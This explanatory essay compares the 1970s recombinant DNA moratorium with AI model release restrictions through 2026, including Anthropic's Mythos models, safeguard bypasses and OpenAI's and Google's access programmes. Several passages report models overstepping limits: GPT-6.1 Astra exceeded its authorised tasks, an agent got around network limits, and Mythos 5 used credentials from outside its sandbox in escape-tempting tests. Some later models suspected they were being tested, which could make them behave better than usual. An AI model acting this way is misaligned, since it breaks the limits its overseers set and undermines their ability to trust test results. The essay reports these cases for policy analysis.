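In July 2019, between OpenAI's second and third releases, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) examined more closely what AI researchers might borrow from laboratory biosafety, computer security, and the review boards that approve experiments on people. Their paper, *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, dealt with the artificial production of text, images, audio and video.

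Ovadya and Whittlestone argued that careful release could help because access to a technology is hard to reverse, an effect they call an "access ratchet". Suppose researchers develop a way to clone voices. A criminal has to learn that the method exists, find someone able to use it, and discover that it makes fraud more profitable. Each step takes time, and withholding code or a finished program can slow some of them. Once an easy program is widely available, nobody can restore the earlier difficulty. A delay could give banks and telephone companies time to build defences, even if it could not keep the technique secret for ever.

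The biosafety measures they listed were fixed procedures, safety officers, training, building design, external audits and safety levels. They also noted that specialist bodies, such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), decide which level applies. They then proposed equivalents for AI, including outside experts to assess risks, rules for choosing among types of release, and organisations to manage the process.

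Staged release was one option on their list, with steps that either followed a fixed timetable or depended on outside events. Another option, "release safety levels", adapted the biological scheme more freely. Researchers or organisations would apply for recognition as safe, undergo an audit, and then gain access to all material at a given level. Developers would use the levels to decide who could have which models, whereas biology laboratories use them to decide what precautions to take with a microbe. The trusted-access programmes of 2026 resemble the idea, although each company does its own vetting.

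Ovadya and Whittlestone recommended no single approach and acknowledged that they had not investigated how well these practices worked in their original fields. Their paper therefore draws designs for AI rules from biosafety but provides no evidence that the rules would reduce misuse. They also identified problems that any such rules would face. Progress may be so gradual that nobody can say where dangerous research begins, and two harmless pieces of work may become dangerous when combined. Some groups may refuse to join an agreement and gain an advantage over those that do.

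In their other paper of that year, Whittlestone and Ovadya focused more on who decides. Specialist organisations classify microbes by risk, which limits researchers' freedom to declare the organisms they work with harmless. Whittlestone and Ovadya hoped that similar institutions for AI could lend legitimacy to decisions about publication and stop laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse to withhold results. OpenAI, by contrast, decided for itself when to release each version of GPT-2.

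### The 2023 letter asking for a pause

The most prominent request for a halt in AI research came in March 2023, in an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It proposed that developers and independent experts use the time to write shared safety rules, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not quickly agree to pause.

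This call for a pause in training was closer in form to the Berg letter than anything OpenAI had done with GPT-2. It was addressed to a whole field and called for a temporary halt to a named class of work while people prepared precautions. It left much AI research free to continue, and GPT-4 could have stayed on sale because the proposed pause covered only training.

Even so, they did not name recombinant DNA. To show that society had paused dangerous technologies before, they listed human cloning, changes to the human germline (the genes that people pass on to their children), gain-of-function research and eugenics. They did quote the Asilomar AI Principles on the need to plan for advanced AI with care. Those principles came from an AI conference that had borrowed the name of the 1975 meeting. No leading AI company announced a pause in response to the letter.

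Several of the examples in the letter are practices that many countries ban or restrict, with no obvious end, because people object to the practice itself. The recombinant DNA moratorium, by contrast, briefly interrupted work that nearly all the scientists involved wanted to resume. It would have been a better precedent for a six-month pause, but less useful to anyone who hoped the pause would become permanent.

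### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

On 19 September 2023, six months after the letter, Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which used biology as the basis for company rules on catastrophic risks from increasingly capable models. The company was concerned, for example, that people might use a model to make biological weapons, or that models might cause destruction by acting on their own against their designers' intentions.

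The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic described as "modeled loosely after" the US government's biosafety levels. The biosafety levels run from 1, for work with microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, to 4, for the most dangerous pathogens. The CDC and NIH first published them in 1984, basing them partly on the four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, in the NIH's 1976 guidelines for recombinant DNA research, and partly on older schemes for handling infectious microbes and tumour viruses.

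In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn, Anthropic explained why it thought AI needed such a scheme. It asked people to imagine that each new model of car had some chance of suddenly gaining a dangerous power, such as firing a rocket boost. The manufacturer would have to test for new powers often and know in advance what to do if it found one. Anthropic credited the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, with first suggesting policies of this kind.

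Each AI Safety Level therefore takes the form of a conditional promise. Under the 2023 policy, existing models such as Anthropic's own Claude belonged to level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed an early ability to act autonomously. The move to level 3 was meant to work as follows:

1. Anthropic would test a model for the dangerous abilities during training, each time the effective amount of computing grew fourfold, and repeat the tests every three months to allow for better tools and techniques.
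2. If the tests suggested that the model had reached level 3, the company would have to protect the weights well enough to stop criminals and other attackers outside government from stealing them.
3. Before releasing the model, the company would ask experts to try to get seriously dangerous help from it. The safeguards would pass only if the experts failed.
4. If the company could not yet meet these requirements, it would wait.

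The last step was Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which committed the company to pause training larger models, delay releasing new ones, or do both whenever its safety procedures fell behind. A finding about a model's abilities could therefore halt research as well as delay a release.

Only part of this scheme has a close counterpart in biology. Protecting the weights is similar to containment, because it keeps something dangerous inside the laboratory. The rules for release have no equivalent in the biosafety levels, which cover how to work with a microbe safely, not how to prepare it for millions of customers. Anthropic had to devise tests for release, and it borrowed a method from computer security in which the test is passed if skilled attackers fail.

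Anthropic's 2025 revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the company's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. It says the rules should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". The first two aims recall the decisions at Asilomar to match containment to the estimated risk and to revise the precautions as evidence came in. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy again in February 2026.

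The company first applied its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make biological or similar weapons, though it had not established this. As at Asilomar, incomplete evidence led to stronger precautions. Customers still received the model because the levels were designed to require safeguards for release, not necessarily to prevent it.

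### Citing the precedent and resembling it

By 2025, AI had also entered discussions about biotechnology. That February, scientists and policy specialists marked the fiftieth anniversary of the recombinant DNA conference with another meeting at Asilomar, called *The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology*. AI in biotechnology was one of its five themes. The organisers were interested in how AI could change biological research, for instance by helping people design new proteins. Including AI on the agenda does not show that they thought the 1975 rules were suitable for releasing language models.

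Among the release decisions, GPT-2 has the clearest stated connection to biology, though OpenAI mentioned only debates about publication. Claude Opus 4 is connected indirectly through the AI Safety Levels, which were derived from biosafety. Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, is the best-known case of that year but is harder to trace to the precedent. Anthropic said its safety policy did not require the restriction, so the AI Safety Levels did not require it either.

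In both the restriction on Mythos Preview and the Berg letter of 1974, people with a powerful new technique chose caution before anyone had measured the harm. But Anthropic had already built the model and continued to use it, while the letter's signatories asked scientists, including themselves, not to do certain experiments.

OpenAI's pauses in training in August and September 2026 are closer to the moratorium, because they stopped work inside the laboratory. The company cited its models' abilities in cyberattacks and an agent that had got around its network limits. The Berg committee, by contrast, had asked a whole field to wait because of a danger that nobody had yet observed.

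## Which AI models have been withheld or restricted in 2026, and on what evidence?

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all kept powerful models from the general public, at least for a time, usually because they feared that criminals or hostile states would use the models to attack computer systems. Anthropic published detailed evidence for that fear when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of doubts about the model's own behaviour.

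### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. Eleven outside organisations joined at launch. Nine were technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access.

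Partners could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits towards the cost. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

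Anthropic thought that other developers would soon match the model's abilities and that some might release their models carelessly. It wanted defenders to repair the most important software before that happened.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compare the model with fuzzers, programs that feed software large amounts of random input to make it fail. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now depend on them. The researchers expect language models to follow the same course, although attackers could gain the advantage at first if developers release models carelessly. The history of fuzzers gives some support to this long-term optimism, but developers can't use it to predict how long the dangerous period will last, and so how long to restrict a model.

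### What Anthropic's tests found

The most striking result was Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw to attack a program. Anthropic tested whether its models could exploit a set of flaws that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed these flaws in the browser's next version. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more cases.

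These exploits did not endanger Firefox users with an up-to-date browser. The result matters because it shows how quickly the ability to write exploits had improved in a model only two months newer. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names this ability as one of the main reasons for the limited release. A model that only finds flaws helps both attackers and defenders, because defenders have to find a flaw to repair it. Exploits are more useful to attackers, although defenders also write them to prove that a flaw is serious.

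Another test, covering about 1,000 open-source projects, graded the worst failure a model could cause on a five-level scale, from a simple crash to complete control of the program. With one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 starting points, Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level in ten programs, all fully patched.

Ten successes in 7,000 attempts is a low rate, but an attacker may need only one, and attempts are cheap. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20,000 running the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They found several dozen problems, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic engineers without formal security training also asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

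Anthropic ran these tests itself, and its largest claim, that the model had found thousands of severe flaws, was the hardest to check. Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the remaining reports would include over a thousand more critical flaws if they were equally accurate. But Anthropic's procedure was to send contractors the reports that looked most severe, so the 198 may not have been typical. The individual flaws are better evidence than the estimate, because maintainers can confirm each one when they repair it.

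### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers usually handle a dangerous flaw through coordinated disclosure, keeping the details private while the software's maintainer prepares a fix. A deadline discourages the maintainer from delaying indefinitely. OpenAI had compared its handling of GPT-2 to this practice.

Anthropic checked and sorted Mythos Preview's reports of flaws, had contractors examine the most severe, and then sent them to maintainers. It would publish the details of a flaw no later than 135 days after reporting it (90 days plus a further 45).

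The human checks kept small teams of maintainers from receiving more reports than they could handle, but also slowed the repairs. When Anthropic announced the model, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws. The 135 days began only when Anthropic reported a flaw, so flaws still waiting for a human check had no deadline.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this secrecy made some of their claims difficult to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes of documents describing various flaws and exploits. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document, and any change to the document produces a different string. When Anthropic publishes one of these documents, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the company had already written it in April. Until then, outsiders cannot use the hash to judge whether the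 flaw is real or serious.

Project Glasswing extended the idea behind vulnerability disclosure from single flaws to a whole model. It gave defenders time to fix their software before attackers had similar tools. The comparison suits Mythos Preview better than it suited GPT-2, because programmers can fix the software that Mythos Preview puts at risk.

But under coordinated disclosure, a single flaw has a known maintainer and a repair, and the details come out by a fixed date even if the maintainer is not ready. Anthropic gave no date for lifting the restriction because programmers keep writing new code and stronger models find flaws that earlier ones missed, so the repair work has no obvious end. It said it would make models of this class widely available once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and that it would first try those safeguards on a less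 dangerous model. Anthropic could judge for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

### A public version with safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with cybersecurity safeguards and gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards.

Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If they detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. They also looked for distillation, which is training a rival model on another model's answers. Anthropic set the classifiers to block too much rather than too little.

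More than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to the older model. That figure covers all sessions, most of which had nothing to do with security or viruses, so it gives little idea of how often the classifiers interrupted biologists.

Anthropic's evidence for the safeguards came mainly from attempts to defeat them. It offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, and nobody found one in over 1,000 hours of testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not prevent such techniques entirely. It aimed to make them slow and difficult enough that it could detect them in time, and it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help with detection.

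In April Anthropic justified the restriction by citing the danger of cyberattacks, but in June it gave biological misuse equal prominence. Its models had beaten specialised programs at predicting a property of viruses used in gene therapy, and the company feared that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. This evidence is indirect, because Anthropic inferred the harmful skill from a test of a useful one. The company planned to let selected biologists use the model without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. It had no clear timeline for opening Mythos 5 to more users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

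### The suspension in June

On 12 June, the US government issued the order that took both models offline. It covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company shut off access for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality as they connected. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit.

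Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the technique narrow and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported further tests in which every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the technique gave attackers nothing new, though it did show that the classifiers could miss requests they should have blocked.

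Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a fragile truce.

The order had also cut off Mythos 5, although its approved users had no cybersecurity safeguards to bypass. Some US organisations regained access after the government approved it on 26 June, but Glasswing's foreign partners were still waiting at the end of the month.

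Neither side could cite an agreed rule for how serious a bypass must be before a company should withdraw a model. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass technique by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first two.

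### How access changed in the autumn

When Anthropic updated the models, it again made one version public and restricted the other. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as security and life sciences. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security teams can apply for one of three levels of access. It moved the members of Glasswing, which had begun with chosen partners, into one of those levels, so other security teams can now apply for the same access.

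Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The fall in blocked requests is not enough to confirm or refute this, because it could result from either more accurate or more permissive classifiers.

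Business customers outside the verification programme can now use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and tracks the repairs. This gives them some of the model's defensive benefits without letting them send it arbitrary requests.

By November, Anthropic was restricting the use of several strong models without safeguards, rather than access to one exceptional model. The company tests how many previously published flaws a model can rediscover. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 78.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 81.3 per cent for Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, with its safeguards switched off. Carlini and colleagues had pointed out in April that a model may do well on such tests by remembering known flaws from its training. But Anthropic evidently takes Opus 5.5's ability seriously, because security teams must apply to the same programme to use that model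 with fewer blocks.

### Restrictions at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google named similar dangers but drew the limits in different places.

| Model and month of announcement | Main risk | First users | What widened access, or would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Cyberattacks | About 50 organisations in Project Glasswing | Safeguards strong enough for a public version |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, April | Cyberattacks | Verified security workers | Verification of more people |
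| GPT-Rosalind, April | Misuse of biology | Approved companies in the United States | Approval of organisations in other countries, from September |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Cyberattacks and misuse of biology | Glasswing partners | Applications from security teams and biologists |
| GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions, September | Cyberattacks | A small group of testers | Vetting of more defenders |
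| GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | The model's own behaviour | No public release | Evidence that the model keeps to its authorised tasks |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September | Misuse, and the model's own behaviour | Vetted cyber defenders and Google's staff | More safety work, then release to paying customers in October |

A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of an existing model modified to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI also extended its access programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, as described in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Anthropic had chosen its first partners, but OpenAI let people apply and wanted to rely on automated identity checks rather than case-by-case decisions by its staff.

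Willison (2026) explains in a blog note on the announcement that applicants can verify their identity by sending a photo of a government ID to an outside company, Persona. This check doesn't establish what applicants intend, but it may deter people who don't want OpenAI to be able to trace an attack to them.

OpenAI's evidence included scores from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's models improved from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent that November. These scores showed how fast the ability was growing, but they came from earlier models and did not measure how dangerous GPT-5.4-Cyber was. OpenAI said it was planning each new release as though the model could reach "High", the level of cyber ability at which its safety framework requires stronger precautions. In May it began a limited preview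 of a successor, described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026).

In September GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI classified as "Critical", the level above "High". The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported at the time that only a small group of testers would get its full functions. According to a headline carried with Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, by November OpenAI also had GPT-6 Cyber, which can find and exploit security flaws.

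OpenAI restricted GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research, because of the risk of biological misuse. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) linked the launch to researchers' warnings that models trained on biological data could help people design dangerous pathogens. More than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on such data. Their warning was about these models in general and was not a result from testing GPT-Rosalind.

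At first, only companies in the United States could apply for access to GPT‑Rosalind. According to The Decoder, they had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit use to approved staff in secure systems. OpenAI opened the programme to organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to an update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), but it still decided which organisations were eligible.

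Google's restriction was the shortest. The company announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to trusted testers and to cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out unusually detailed terms. Google checks applicants' security history and ethical record. Organisations must track their employees' use of the model, may give it only to their internal security teams, and may not share or resell access.

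Tulsee Doshi, who leads the product, said that starting this way gave Google "more confidence" and put the model in defenders' hands sooner, as quoted in Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*. Two weeks later Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Two weeks is at the short end of the time Solaiman thought substantial research between stages would need, and it gave defenders little time to fix what they found. Free Gemini users still could not use Argon, but that limit concerned payment rather than safety.

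### Dangerous users and unreliable models

Vetting users and blocking requests protect only against misuse, because neither stops a model from doing something its user didn't ask for. An unreliable model could break into somebody else's system even if an honest security team had given it a harmless task.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had exceeded its authority in the company's own tests. Vetting customers more carefully would not have solved that problem. OpenAI did release another model with the same version number: *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) lists GPT-6.1 Sol among the models released in the last days of September.

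Anthropic's restrictions on the Mythos models mainly addressed misuse. When the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it rated their tendency to act against people's wishes as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so any such tendency would also have reached the public through Fable 5.

Anthropic later compared its models in more than 1,800 scenarios, and the results were less reassuring about the June models. The tests used a deliberately weakened sandbox, and in most scenarios a model could complete its task only by escaping. Help Net Security reported how often each model used login details or files from outside the sandbox.

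| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Anthropic designed the scenarios to make escape tempting, so the 39 per cent rate at which Mythos 5 broke its limits does not apply to ordinary tasks. The improvement since June is large but may not be entirely real, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

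Before widening access to Argon, Google worked to prevent it from helping with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Google also strengthened its testing environments and monitored the model's reasoning and actions so that it could stop the model if necessary. Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon, so restricting outside access would not have protected Google's own systems if the monitoring had failed.

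### Was the warning an advertisement?

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, Zachary Lipton suspected that the decision was a way of creating hype. Sceptics had more reason to suspect this of Anthropic, which had a product to sell. Anthropic said its model could outdo nearly every human expert, and it chose well-known companies as the first users, who would become paying customers once their credits ran out. It also published a 244-page model card, a document on the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* pointed out that the company had never before done this for a model it was not selling commercially.

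The partners were not entirely independent either, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Project Glasswing participants could use Mythos Preview through all three.

Anthropic's best reply is that people outside the company could check part of the evidence. The maintainers of OpenBSD, the video software FFmpeg and the Linux operating system received reports of flaws and repaired them. The repairs show that the flaws were real, though Anthropic could still have exaggerated their importance in its publicity. By limiting sales, Anthropic also gave up revenue, at least in the short term.

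It is hard to say how much revenue Anthropic lost by restricting access, because it may not have had enough computers to serve everyone. It did not cite capacity as a reason in April, but in June it rolled out Fable 5 to subscribers in stages because it expected high demand that would be hard to predict and meet. A shortage would mean that Anthropic gave up less revenue, but it would not make the danger any less real.

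As with GPT-2, a company can use the same ability both to warn about a model and to promote it, so what Anthropic did after April says more about its motives than the attention it received. It replaced the restricted model with a public version nine weeks later, at less than half the price, which does not suggest that it was trying to profit from scarcity for as long as possible. But Anthropic could also advertise the public version as the safe form of a model it had called dangerous.

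### Who chooses the defenders?

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic decided who could use its strongest model to defend themselves. Most of the named launch partners were large American technology companies rather than the hospitals and small firms that attackers also threaten.

Anthropic argues for this choice on the grounds that many organisations depend on the same software. If Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux fix a flaw, everyone who installs the fix benefits without using the model. Starting with the makers of widely used software could therefore protect more people than giving access to the same number of hospitals. This works less well for software that only one organisation uses, and for anyone slow to install fixes.

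Anthropic reported in June that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and it then added organisations in more than fifteen countries to the group. OpenAI's programme did more to meet the objection because it had admitted individuals from the start, but users had to hand over identity documents.

Developers still set the terms after membership widened, and some of those terms protect their commercial position as well as the public. Anthropic's block on distillation, for example, is meant to keep a rival in an authoritarian country from copying a dangerous ability and releasing it without safeguards, but it also makes it harder for any competitor to catch up. Google tells organisations that want to join Fairwind to contact their Google Cloud account team, and sends those that are not yet customers to a page on how to become one.

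In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over large security projects of this kind. As of November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still deciding on applications to their own programmes.

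## Where does the comparison with recombinant DNA hold, and where does it fail?

Recombinant DNA research is a good precedent for taking precautions before anyone has measured a danger, and for making them stricter where the estimated risk is higher. It is a poor guide to whether rival companies will hold back together. It also offers almost no evidence about deliberate misuse, the reason developers have most often given for withholding AI models.

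### Grace's six tests, eleven years later

In 2015, Grace compared Asilomar with early AI safety work on six features: novelty, scientific concern, complexity, the remedy's other uses, feedback and timing. She found them alike in most respects, apart from their support among leading scientists and, above all, their timing. Several of her judgements about AI no longer fit, especially for a developer deciding what to do with a model it has already built.

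Scientific concern has changed a great deal since Grace observed that AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce AI risk. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) recounts that by May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had backed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development. El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* (2026) contrasts the scientists who raised the alarm in the 1970s with the technology magnates who do so now. The contrast is too sharp, since Bengio and Hinton are scientists, but a company head's warning can serve the company's interests in ways that Berg's letter did not serve his laboratory's.

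For release decisions, the two cases now barely differ in timing. Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview when the company announced that it would restrict the model, just as biologists in 1974 had already planned their experiments.

Grace also found that neither field had a good intermediate measure of success. As an example of such a measure, she gave the level of carbon dioxide in the air, which people can track to learn whether they are making a climate disaster less likely. AI developers now have partial measures, such as how long skilled testers take to defeat a safeguard or how many flaws maintainers have repaired, and can use them to adjust their plans before giving more people access. It remains uncertain how closely these measures track the harm itself.

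The novelty of the danger and the usefulness of the remedy also look different now than they did in 2015. People then commonly discussed dangers such as universal unemployment and government by machines, for which nobody had a ready policy. Break-ins to computer systems are familiar, and so is repairing software to prevent them. Those repairs are worth making even if no criminal ever obtains a model like Mythos Preview, just as better laboratory practice was worth having whether or not recombinant bacteria were dangerous. Withholding the model, like the moratorium, has little value unless the danger is real.

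By these tests, a release decision in 2026 resembles Asilomar more closely than AI safety work did in 2015. But Grace chose the tests to learn whether early preparation was hopeless, so they leave out rivals, thieves and malicious customers.

### The two cases side by side

| Feature | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Restricted AI models, 2019–26 |
|---|---|---|
| What people restrained | Experiments they had not yet done | Access to a finished model |
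| Main fear | Accidental escape | Deliberate misuse, and lately models that exceed their instructions |
| Copying | Organisms multiply, and the methods were public | Weights copy exactly, but API access gives users no copy |
| Who could enforce restraint | Colleagues, then the main funder | Each company, and occasionally a government |
| Who could defect | A growing number of laboratories | A few companies for the strongest models, many more for weaker ones |
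| Commercial stakes | Small but rising | Very large |
| Safe testing | Difficult, and mostly after the pause | Possible for a model's abilities, much less so for users' behaviour |

### Experiments and finished products

The 1974 letter asked biologists to stop before they had created the organisms they feared, so it is more like pausing training than withholding a finished model.

The letter from Berg's group asked colleagues only to defer experiments, and Berg's laboratory had published its method of joining DNA two years earlier. Some accounts make the episode look more like the AI case than it was. Aidinoff and Kaiser's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says the group pressed for a halt to publication as well as research, which would make it a direct precedent for withholding.

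A defender of the comparison can reply that AI has no clear line between an experiment and a product. Shevlane points out that AI researchers build the things they study, and that the best description of a model is the model itself. A biologist could describe a new plasmid in a journal without sending readers the bacteria, but an AI researcher who followed the field's custom of sharing code and weights released a working model. Keeping the weights private therefore serves some of the same purpose in AI that containment served in biology. This is a good argument against open-weight release but a weaker one against API access, because API users never receive the weights.

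### Accidents and deliberate misuse

The biologists of 1974 worried mainly about accidents, and the Asilomar organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. AI developers, by contrast, have aimed most of their restrictions at criminals and hostile states. Unlike an escaped bacterium, an attacker studies the defences and can try a new method whenever the developer blocks an old one. Several years without an incident are therefore less reassuring about misuse than about accidents, because the next attacker may be more skilful than the last.

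The good outcome of recombinant DNA research applies only to accidents. Grace calls intentional hazards "a different story". David Baltimore told her that natural organisms would still be a more promising basis for a weapon than engineered ones, partly because a synthetic weapon would need testing that might be hard to do. He said this in 2015, before developers began restricting AI models for fear that they would help people design viruses.

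Baltimore also thought that concern about engineered weapons had probably drawn attention away from natural ones. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by guarding against one dramatic use of its model while criminals rely on simpler tools.

Some dangers from AI don't involve an ill-intentioned user. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had exceeded its authorised tasks. The remedy for that is closer to biological containment, with enclosed environments, monitoring and limits on what the model can reach. But biologists had the advantage that bacteria behave the same way whether or not somebody is testing them. Some recent Claude models have expressed suspicion that they were in a test, and a model that suspects this may behave differently.

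### What nobody can take back

The argument for caution before an irreversible step applies to open-weight release about as well as it did to recombinant bacteria, because nobody can reliably recall either. It applies much less to API access, which a developer can withdraw.

The weakened *E. coli* strains have no dependable equivalent for published model weights, because anyone with a copy can train the model to ignore its safeguards. But weights are less dangerous than a microbe in one respect, since a stolen model does nothing until somebody runs it on suitable computers, whereas an escaped pathogen would spread without help.

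### Who could have broken ranks?

The moratorium held because researchers chose to observe it, not because few people could have broken it. The field was small, but the technique was becoming easy. Berg told Grace that making such molecules soon required no special skill, that all the materials were on sale, and that it could now be a high school experiment. More people could probably have broken the moratorium in 1974 than can train one of the most powerful AI models today.

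Restrictions on AI have depended more than those on recombinant DNA on other groups being unable to do the same work. OpenAI could limit access to models like GPT-2 while they were expensive to copy, but once several groups could copy them, some of them published their versions. The high cost of training the strongest models makes an agreement easier to reach, because a handful of companies can negotiate more easily than hundreds. But each company also has far more to gain by leaving an agreement, and the cost of training a model of any given ability tends to fall.

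*What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (Fountain, 2026) treats the AI race as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. It treats Asilomar as a case where scientists solved such a problem. Suppose two companies each have a model that can write exploits. If both wait, defenders gain time and neither company loses customers to the other. If one releases its model, it wins customers, and attackers can get the ability even if the other company waits. Each company therefore has a reason to release as soon as it expects its rival to.

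Biologists had less incentive to break their moratorium than AI companies have to release a model early, because a laboratory that broke it could not claim credit without admitting the breach. A company that releases a model early simply announces a new product. But if AI developers agreed to hold back, they could check one another's releases more easily than their research, because a release is public and a model can be trained in secret.

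A more recent case suggests how much has to go right. In December 2024 scientists published a warning in *Science* against creating mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Immune systems and antibiotics might not work against them. The paper's lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a large US grant for such research. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes the success of the halt so far to five conditions:

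- Researchers accepted that the damage would be impossible to contain.
- Investors had not paid anyone to develop such organisms.
- So few people did the work that they could reach an agreement.
- Governments did not see mirror life as a race they had to win.
- Leading researchers were willing to give up their own projects.

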